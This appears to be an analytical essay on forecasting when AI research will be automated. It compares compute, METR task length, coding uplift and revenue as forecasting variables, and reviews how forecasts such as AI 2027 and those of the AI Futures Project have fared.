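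Only the growth-rate error grows in proportion to the time remaining. If growth is 10% slower than a forecaster thinks, a milestone one year away slips by about five weeks and one four years away by about five months. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt extrapolated a 170-day doubling time and projected that AI would do month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years, but had little confidence in extrapolating that far. Those four years contain 8.6 doublings, which would take about two years and seven months at the 3.6 months per doubling that METR later measured.

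### Compute, task length and uplift compared

Suppose a forecaster who uses training compute is unsure of the threshold by three orders of magnitude, which is modest compared with the 17 between Cotra's lowest and highest anchors. At a growth rate of 0.65 orders of magnitude a year, that uncertainty corresponds to 4.6 years in the forecast date. A threefold error in the size of today's largest run shifts the date by only nine months. Across Epoch AI's interval for the growth rate, four- to sixfold a year, the time needed to grow by four orders of magnitude varies by a year and a half. Measuring the trend better would therefore do little to narrow the forecast.

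The AI Futures Project reports that Kokotajlo changed two inputs to his task-length extrapolation in April 2026. He cut the 80% time horizon required for the Automated Coder from three years to one, and the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. The lower threshold removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months. The faster doubling time matters about three times as much. A three-year threshold is 12.3 doublings away from the 80% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, so cutting 1.5 months from each doubling brings the date forward by a year and a half. Together, the two changes would bring the date forward by two years, but Kokotajlo's median moved by only about a year and a half, probably because the group's model already assumed that doublings would get shorter.

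Current task length is uncertain mainly because agents do much worse on companies' own work than on METR's tasks. For OpenAI, Naam compared estimates for the same models and found a 33-fold gap, equivalent to 20 months of growth in task length. The gap is 133-fold, or 28 months, if OpenAI's internal figure is instead compared with the estimated horizon of the industry's best model in September.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company had built an automated "research intern" by September. OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can meet that definition and still have an 80% horizon of minutes if it finishes some long tasks but often fails at short ones. A forecaster has to decide whether the definition or the horizon describes the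 agent's present ability.

Errors in METR's human timings affect the level of the time-horizon trend more than its growth rate. ErnestScribbler estimates that they could shift horizons by 1.2 doublings but change the doubling time by less than 10%. A 10% error in the doubling time shifts the forecast date as much as a 1.2-doubling error in the level only when the threshold is 12 doublings away. Starting from a 40-hour horizon, that threshold would be a horizon of about 80 working years.

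For uplift, the choice of threshold affects the forecast date less than the present value does. Forecasters extrapolate uplift minus 1, so thresholds of 10 and 40 are 2.1 doublings apart, or about 11 months if each doubling takes five months. Present values of 1.2 and 4 are 3.9 doublings apart, or about 20 months.

Some of the disagreement about present uplift is over what to measure. In METR's (2026) survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported a larger gain in speed than in value. The gain in value can instead be larger when AI lets people do more valuable work. Starting from the survey's figures for value instead of speed would delay the forecast by 5 to 12 months.

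The table compares the three variables, and each entry gives the range considered and how many months that range moves the date. The baseline gaps are four orders of magnitude for compute, from 40 hours to one working year for task length, and from 2 to 20 for uplift.

| Source of uncertainty | Training compute | Task length | Coding uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3 orders of magnitude: 55 | 1 or 3 years: 6 | 10 or 40: 11 |
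| Present value | Threefold: 9 | 33-fold: 20 | 1.2 or 4: 20 |
| Growth rate | 4× or 6× a year: 18 | Doubling in 3.6 or 7 months: 19 | Doubling in 2 or 5 months: 13 |
| Combined, if independent | 59 | 29 | 26 |

The ranges are not equally conservative, so the small difference between the last two columns means little. The errors also may not be independent. For example, METR's revised task set raised GPT-5's horizon and shortened the doubling time, and each change makes the forecast date earlier.

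### How the variables compare

The last two columns of this table are rough judgements.

| Variable | Length of record | Past breaks in trend | Measurable by outsiders | Clarity of threshold | Ease of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Since 2010 | None clear | Roughly, less so since early 2025 | Very low | Low, though developers can move compute to other stages |
| Effective compute | Since 2012 | Hard to tell, because estimates of the rate disagree | Roughly | Low | Moderate, through the tests used to calculate it |
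| Pretraining loss | Since 2022 | OpenAI's fell seven times as fast from early 2026 | No | Low | High |
| ECI | Since 2021 | Growth nearly doubled in 2024 | Yes | Low | Moderate |
| Task length | Since 2019 | Growth sped up in 2024 | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Moderate | Moderate |
| Revenue | Since 2024 for Anthropic | Slowed in autumn 2026 | Yes | Low | Moderate, through prices and accounting |
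| Uplift | Since 2025 | Too short to tell | Barely | High | High, because it relies on self-reports |
| Pace of progress | Since 2024 at Anthropic | Roughly doubled from late 2025 | In part | High for takeoff speed, low for automation | High, because the company controls the data |

Compute and uplift fit the trade-off well, but several variables between them do not. Pretraining loss comes early in the chain, yet OpenAI's loss trend broke more sharply in 2026 than the ECI trend ever has. Pretraining loss also has a short public record, outsiders cannot measure it, and its threshold is unclear, so it shares weaknesses with variables at both ends of the chain.

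One reason for the break is that the loss record covers only OpenAI's models. The compute trend follows the largest training runs by any developer, so a stalled project at one company hardly affects it. Forecasters cannot build a comparable series for loss because companies test their models on different text.

Revenue is an exception at the other end of this trade-off. It is close to what customers find useful, and public companies have to report it, but nobody has a good argument for a particular threshold. The growth rate of total revenue can also change when no individual company's does. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic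 tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share rose.

For example, if one company earns $9 billion and grows 3.5-fold a year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold a year, their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third. A forecaster who looked only at the total would see growth accelerating, although neither company's growth rate had changed.

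Task length does better than the ECI on both sides of the supposed trade-off because it has a longer record and a threshold that people can at least discuss in hours of work. But forecasters disagree about how much its growth sped up in 2024. Epoch AI puts the speed-up at 40% in October, compared with 90% for the ECI in April. *METR Time Horizons*, using the revised task set, reports growth rising from about threefold to tenfold a year, which roughly doubles the orders of magnitude gained each year.

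A clear threshold is also of limited use when the measurement is noisy. Anthropic has defined an early-warning threshold for AI's acceleration of its research, but the company and METR could not agree whether the models Anthropic had in July 2026 had already crossed that threshold.

### Chaining one variable to another

Forecasters can try to combine a steady trend with a clear threshold by chaining variables. They extend one near the start of the chain, then convert the result into one near the end. A forecast might go from effective compute to the ECI and from there to uplift:

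doublings of (uplift − 1) per year = orders of magnitude per year × ECI points per order of magnitude × doublings per ECI point

With effective compute growing by 1.13 orders of magnitude a year, each order of magnitude adding 13.3 ECI points, and each point adding 0.16 doublings, uplift minus 1 doubles 2.4 times a year, or once every five months. Kokotajlo assumed this growth rate directly, but calculating it from compute growth lets a forecaster see what happens if chip supply slows.

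The disadvantage is that each conversion adds error. If each of the three factors could independently be wrong by 20%, the product could be wrong by about 35%, or about seven months on a 21-month forecast. If all three were 20% too high, the growth rate would be 73% too high.

Errors can also cancel, but only while conditions stay the same. A forecaster who overestimates how fast algorithms are improving will underestimate how many ECI points each order of magnitude brings, because the forecast has to match the observed 15 points a year. If training compute then stops growing, only efficiency gains raise the ECI. If efficiency triples every year, the ECI rises 6.3 points a year and takes 4.7 years to gain 30 points. If efficiency grows tenfold every year, it rises 9.1 points a year and takes 3.3 years. Forecasts that assume these two rates would agree before the slowdown, but afterwards they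 would differ by almost a year and a half on how long a 30-point gain takes.

The conversion between variables can matter more than the measurement of either. In the simple timelines model that Thomas Kwa wrote for METR, the share of research tasks that AI can automate follows an S-curve:

AI's share = sigmoid(v × ln(effective compute / compute needed for a 50% share))

The parameter v measures how readily extra capability turns into automation. Kwa guessed that 1/v was between 1.5 and 4.2, so effective compute would have to grow between 4.5-fold and 67-fold to raise AI's share from 50% to 73%. He put the share at 25% to 50% in January 2026 and assumed that effective compute was growing 13-fold a year.

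If that growth stayed constant, the share would reach 99% after 5.7 years at the middle values, close to the full model's median of 2032. Varying the initial share across its whole range changes the wait by 1.2 years, while varying 1/v changes it by 5.4 years. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, v was also one of the two parameters with the largest effect, along with how quickly further software improvements get harder to find.

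Converting one quantity into another can magnify or shrink errors. When Cotra worked backwards from Anthropic's pace of progress to its researchers' labour, the last step squared the speed-up, so a range of two to three became four to nine. Working forwards, that step takes a square root, so a fourfold uncertainty about labour becomes a twofold uncertainty about algorithmic progress. Forecasters can therefore predict the pace from a rough estimate of uplift, but they need a precise estimate of the pace to infer uplift.

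A chained forecast also depends on how the two variables moved together in the past. Lifland and colleagues estimated how much uplift each extra ECI point had brought and extrapolated the increase in that ratio. This put the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher in December 2027 if employees' reports of their own uplift were accurate. The date moved up to July 2027 if AI had provided no meaningful automation a year earlier, because all of the speed-up would then have happened within that year, and uplift would have been growing faster.

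### The dispute over whether uplift narrows the forecast

In the note that introduced the simple model, Kwa said that even rough estimates of uplift could give "much tighter confidence intervals" than task length. He was objecting to the AI Futures Project's model, in which changing one uncertain parameter could move the forecast arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter is how much less time each doubling of task length takes than the one before.

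Kwa later argued that recent uplift was already evidence against such late dates. He took an uplift of 1.6 at the start of 2026 from the group's website, which implies that AI did 37.5% of the work. He assumed that AI had done at most 20% a year earlier, which implies an uplift of at most 1.25. On these figures, uplift minus 1 grew at least 2.4-fold in a year, from at most 0.25 to 0.6. If it kept growing 2.4-fold a year, uplift would reach 20 in just under four years.

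A member of the AI Futures Project doubted that uplift gave much tighter intervals, because there was so little evidence about its current value or the curve it follows. The website's figure was also wrong, and the group's actual median was 1.8. With that value, uplift minus 1 had grown 3.2-fold, and the same calculation gives 2.7 years. Raising present uplift by 0.2 shortens the wait by about 15 months, because it increases both the starting point and the growth rate.

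The AI Futures Project had made a similar mistake before. When it graded the predictions in *AI 2027*, it estimated that uplift in late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for early 2025. It had published *AI 2027* before METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down.

Kwa and his critic nevertheless agreed that uplift could plausibly become the better variable by the end of 2026. By August the group already gave uplift the most weight, partly because it expected uplift minus 1 to follow a steadier exponential than task length as effective compute grows. The group still considered task length easier to measure.

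Whether uplift narrows a forecast depends on how certain the forecaster already is about task length. For someone confident that the Automated Coder needs a horizon of one to three years, the combined uncertainties in the first table are 29 months for task length and 26 for uplift, so uplift barely narrows the forecast. For someone who thinks the required horizon could be anywhere from one month to 100 years, the uncertainty for task length rises to about 50 months, and uplift is clearly better. Doubt about whether doubling times are shrinking would widen the task-length forecast further.

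Better data could also reduce the uncertainty about present uplift, whereas no current measurement can show what task length the Automated Coder will need. Some improvements would be easy. Redwood Research, for example, asked Anthropic to publish the survey question that produced its fourfold result and how long employees had spent answering it. In its February progress report, METR (2026) listed automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts as a possible alternative to trials, which have become harder to run.

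Public estimates have not converged yet. Kwa's 2.5 for the second quarter of 2026 and the 12 that Anthropic's employees reported in November are 2.9 doublings apart, or 14 months at five months per doubling. Some of that gap may be real growth between the two dates, and Kwa counted only AI's help with code. But the gap is not much smaller than the 20 months between the estimates of 1.2 and 4 available to forecasters earlier in the year.

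## How the choice of variable has shaped forecasts, and how those forecasts have fared

Over 20 months, the AI Futures Project has used task length, uplift, revenue and the pace of progress to forecast when AI research will be automated. The same few people made all these forecasts, so their record shows how much the dates moved because the variable changed and how much they moved for other reasons.

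### The AI Futures Project's changes of variable

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. They later clarified that 2027 was their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. The medians are later because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. *AI 2027*'s supporting document, *Timelines Forecast*, extrapolated the trend in METR's task lengths to predict when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that does coding work 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer.

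In December 2025 the group replaced this model with the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which put full coding automation about three to five years later, although both models extrapolated task length. Much of the difference came from a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before fully automating coding.

The table shows the group's median dates for the Automated Coder since then.

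| Forecast | Variables | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Task length | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | |
| April 2026 | Task length | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | |
| August 2026 | Task length, uplift and revenue | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Both medians moved by about a year and a half between December and April, although the variable stayed the same. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.5. That change alone shortens a wait of about six years by 13 months. METR's revised task set and results for newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, probably account for most of the rest of the shift.

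In August the group added uplift and revenue, because nobody knew what task length an Automated Coder would need and people disagreed about whether growth in task length would accelerate. Kokotajlo's median moved by about seven months and Lifland's by about five, much less than in April. Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from each of the three variables. His simple uplift calculation gave May 2028, half a year later than his overall median, partly because in the full model uplift doubles faster as full automation approaches, and AI's help with research speeds up progress before then.

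The three authors agreed much more about how early the Automated Coder could arrive than about how late. Lifland and colleagues gave these ranges in August:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

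The early dates are five months apart and the late ones are 40 years apart. All three forecasters combined the same three variables, so the choice of variable cannot explain these differences. They chose different parameter values, weighted the methods differently, and made different allowances for problems outside the model. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of good training data. Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%.

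The largest change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone was multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. One way to get that figure is to assume that progress without AI would have been 1.2 times the earlier pace, and divide 2 by 1.2. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November.

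All the authors now think a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35% to 65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

A forecast from task length alone would hardly have changed in November, because METR's report was evidence about the pace of progress and task lengths were still close to their existing trend. The best agents could finish 40-hour tasks half the time. If their 80% horizon was a tenth of that, or 4 hours, it was nine doublings short of the one working year that Kokotajlo required for the Automated Coder. Agents would reach that length in mid-2029 at 3.6 months per doubling, or in about September 2028 if each doubling took 10%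 less time than the last. The choice of variable therefore mattered partly because it determined which news could change the forecast.

Much of the December 2025 delay came from the group becoming less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before full automation. METR's report also contradicted that view, because it found a large speed-up while people still directed most of the work.

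### Six ways to date the Superhuman AI Researcher

For its November update, the group compared several simple extrapolations with its full model.

| Method | Date | Assumption with a large effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, filtered to match METR | February 2027 | AI already had good research taste in September 2026 and keeps speeding up research |
| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | The recent faster rate continues but does not rise further |
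| Uplift gained per ECI point | July or December 2027 | When AI began to provide meaningful automation |
| Anthropic's automation levels | Late 2027 | The recent shift toward AI-led work continues |
| Davidson's toy model | Sometime in 2027 | Better software alone is enough to keep progress accelerating |
| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Uplift grows exponentially and staff report it accurately |

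The straight-line method extrapolates research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. It gives July 2027 with fixed parameters and September 2027 with uncertain ones. The method does not assume that AI will speed up research any further, so most of its difference from the group's earlier forecasts comes from the higher recent rate of progress.

To get the February date, the group kept only those simulated futures from its existing full model in which AI was multiplying the pace of progress by about 1.7 in November 2026. These futures reach the milestone earlier than the straight line does because they usually start with better research taste and because AI's growing contribution speeds up later progress.

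The starting point is questionable. The median case assumes that AI already matched a median researcher's taste in September 2026. METR's staff judged that none of the evaluation designs models produced for its November update were useful, and the models in Epoch AI's research experiment failed to match a recent human method. Anthropic's unreleased models may be better, but outsiders have little evidence that those models had reached this level.

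Filtering is also risky when the observed outcome is very unlikely under the model. If fewer than 4% of simulated futures match the evidence, those futures may have the right parameter values, or they may have unusual combinations that fit because the model leaves out the real cause of the acceleration. The group looked for errors in its model but reached no strong conclusion.

The group then added a second condition, that AI was multiplying the pace by only 1.2 in May. This made the predicted dates later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is fast, but AI's contribution had grown even faster in the typical simulation that matched only the November figure.

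The latest date comes from staff reports of uplift. The extra output that Anthropic's employees reported doubled about every four months between March and November. If that growth continued from an uplift of 12, uplift would reach about 350 in July 2028. The method would then require far more uplift for a Superhuman AI Researcher than the 20 that Kokotajlo used for the Automated Coder, which is plausible because the researcher also has to decide what to study. The group thinks exponential growth may be too conservative an assumption and that employees may exaggerate, so these errors would partly cancel.

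The gap between this method and the filtered model depends partly on how much faster researchers must work to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research guessed about five times faster, and understood the AI Futures Project's model to require about eight. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed, or about a 40-fold uplift if the observed one was fourfold. Depending on the estimate used, the same pace of progress can therefore imply that AI is doing a moderate or an overwhelming share of the research.

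Forecast dates extrapolated from automation levels or from uplift per index point depend heavily on how forecasters interpret the recent past. The record of automation levels covers only a few months.

### Whether agreement between methods is independent evidence

Kokotajlo was somewhat more confident because his three methods agreed in August. He had guessed the parameters before seeing the results, so he had not adjusted them to make the methods agree.

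However, the three methods were variations on one model. Each used a different variable to set the effective compute that an Automated Coder would require, but all three used the same forecast of growth in effective compute to calculate when developers would reach that level. If growth turned out to be a fifth slower than assumed, a 15-month wait would become about 19 months with all three methods, so their agreement is not evidence that the growth forecast is right.

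The thresholds for task length and revenue are also loose enough to fit many dates. Someone who already expects the Automated Coder in 2028 may, without calculating anything, think of a revenue threshold that AI companies could plausibly reach by then. The group acknowledged that its members might have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views. The agreement shows that Kokotajlo's beliefs about the three variables were consistent with one another, which is weaker evidence than three separate measurements giving the same date.

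The November methods share a different weakness, which is that most of their evidence comes from Anthropic. The company supplied the capability scores METR used, the staff polls and the automation levels. If Anthropic was catching up after a slow period, several methods would overestimate how fast the whole frontier will move. The methods are partly independent, because exaggeration in the staff polls would not affect the capability scores. But six dates clustered around 2027 should count for much less than six forecasts based on separate companies and kinds of data.

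### Disagreement about the variable and disagreement about the milestone

Kwa's simple model, which METR published in February 2026, has eight parameters and does not use task length. It predicts 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. At the time, Lifland and Kokotajlo both used task length to forecast the Automated Coder, but Lifland's median was early 2032 and Kokotajlo's was late 2029. Lifland's forecast was therefore closer to Kwa's than to Kokotajlo's, though Kwa's milestone also includes research work other than coding.

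If effective compute grew by twice as many orders of magnitude per year from January 2026 onward, the simple model's middle values would give late 2028 instead of late 2031. Treating METR's estimate for Anthropic as true of the whole frontier would therefore remove most of the gap between Kwa's date and the AI Futures Project's new ones.

In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for a broader milestone, when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens before 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with excellent forecasting records.

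Comparing 2050 with the AI Futures Project's 2027 exaggerates the disagreement, because an AI could do all of a company's AI research and still be worse than a good lawyer or teacher. A fairer comparison is with Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which must be at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This milestone requires more skill than the panel's but allows a few exceptions, because its definition uses "virtually all" instead of "every". The group gives it a 35% to 65% chance before 2028, so about two decades of disagreement remain after the milestones are roughly matched. The gap may have narrowed somewhat since, because the panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

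Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's assessment has little bearing on this remaining disagreement. People who expect broad automation to take decades often think that progress outside AI research depends on collecting data in each field, which a Superhuman AI Researcher could not do from inside an AI company. METR studied how fast Anthropic was automating its research, not whether the results would carry over to other work. A forecaster could therefore expect the Superhuman AI Researcher years earlier without changing their forecast for broad automation.

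Tadepalli also doubts the size of the research speed-up. Anthropic's staff reported a 12-fold uplift, and Tadepalli had earlier used a more cautious figure of seven. Tadepalli calculates that if AI made each researcher seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing frontier AI. The 98% figure fits a rule in which a team's output rises with the square root of its size, so that a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to a team 49 times as large. Tadepalli suspects that few Anthropic researchers would accept the trade.

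OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question. The median researcher would give up 40% of the team's headcount, or 30% of its compute, to use frontier AI instead of GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Under the same assumptions, this implies a speed-up of about 1.3, which would raise the overall pace of progress by only 10% to 12%. The comparison with Anthropic is imperfect because OpenAI's question measured the advantage over GPT-5.2, not over having no AI. The total speed-up from AI at OpenAI would be higher than 1.3, perhaps much higher. Even so, asking what researchers would give up is probably better than asking them to choose a multiplier.

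Other forecasters started from the same METR report and reached different conclusions:

- Cotra calculated that, if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development.
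- Davidson moved strongly toward earlier full automation of AI research but only moderately toward an intelligence explosion afterwards, and is less confident in one than the AI Futures Project seems to be.

They agree on the variable and roughly on its current value. Davidson is mainly unsure whether a shortage of compute for experiments would slow AI systems down once they had replaced human researchers.

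### How *AI 2027* has fared

The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which compared how far each quantity had moved with how far it was predicted to move. A score of 100% means that progress matched the predicted pace. The overall score was about 65% in February and about 75% by July, with more data. The August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged.

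The scores for individual variables are much more uneven.

| Variable | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Highest AI company valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| 80% task length on METR's tests | Central trajectory of the April 2025 model | 104% of the predicted pace |
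| AI's speed-up of software research | Rising during 2025 | Behind, at about the level first assumed for early 2025 |

The task-length score is 104%, but it falls to 66% when measured against a chart the group had published with an error in its curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo also found that compute growth was mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Their best guess was that no company had trained a model with substantially more compute than GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, but they were very unsure.

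The group has also used the overall score to forecast, by stretching the scenario's calendar. At 65% of the predicted pace, the takeoff that the scenario placed in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The 65% is an average over categories of prediction, but the median over individual predictions was 84%, which would move the start to about May 2027 and the end to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo considered the median a worse indicator. They also expected growth in compute and staff to slow, so their adjusted range was mid-2028 to mid-2030.

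Later evidence has made the scenario's apparent accuracy depend even more on which variable is measured. Lifland and colleagues say METR's November report implies that AI's contribution to the pace of progress is five months ahead of the scenario. In February they had rated AI's speed-up of research as behind schedule. Either this speed-up grew very quickly in nine months, or at least one of the estimates is wrong.

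Companies' internal work, by contrast, suggests that progress is far behind *AI 2027*. Naam compared the task lengths implied by the scenario with those measured on real work at 80% success. The scenario's figures were 111 times as long as OpenAI's and 114 times as long as Google's. At four months per doubling, a gap of that size is more than two years of growth. The scenario can therefore be on schedule, ahead or far behind, depending on whether a forecaster counts METR's test tasks, research speed-up or real work.

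### Who underestimated AI progress

Most other forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts from the previous 18 months, including Todd's own.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
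| LiveCodeBench Pro score (a programming test) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% task length on METR's tests | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | AI researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

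On questions that have already resolved, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and their predictions for the next six months tended to come true in six to 18 months. The underestimates by the other groups are a reason to discount the Forecasting Research Institute's late dates somewhat, since those dates come from the same kinds of forecaster.

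Todd gives two reasons for the early mistakes. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old and new trends, but the faster trend continued. Todd had also read benchmark scores on the wrong scale. On a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, but Todd had treated the first rise more like one from 10% to 12%.

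One surprise, the arrival of reasoning models, probably contributed to most of these misses, so they are not five independent pieces of evidence that forecasters are too cautious. If growth now slowed, the same people could be too optimistic on several questions at once. Todd's revenue forecast may already be too optimistic. Its median was $225 billion for frontier companies by the end of 2026, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic together had about $131 billion in the autumn. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now.

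The size of a forecast's error also depends on the unit. Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year was too low, since the best agents had reached about 40 hours by November. That is 67% longer than the forecast, but only three-quarters of a doubling, or less than three months of growth. Also measured in time, Todd's forecast for FrontierMath was more than three years too late.

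### Older forecasts from training compute

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster began with *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario from 2021. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds that its technical predictions mostly held up and its political and cultural ones mostly did not. Kokotajlo anticipated chatbots that write out their reasoning, followed by agents, and estimated the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which was roughly right. Nardo attributes such successes to extrapolating straight lines on logarithmic charts, and notes that this method works poorly for politics. Forecasts that assume no deliberate slowdown leave out the politics.

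A forecast can get the compute trend right and still get the date badly wrong, as Cotra's 2020 forecast from biological anchors did. It centred on the 2050s. Astral Codex Ten's retrospective, in a passage quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that Cotra and Davidson had been close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. They had left out the growing length of training runs, but their most consequential error was expecting algorithmic efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, when it improved by about 200%.

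Cotra relied mainly on one study, which measured progress in matching AlexNet, an early image-recognition network. Over six years, growth of 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about five, while 200% a year multiplies it by 729. By 2026 the forecast had therefore underestimated effective compute by a factor of about 150, even where its assumptions about hardware and spending were accurate.
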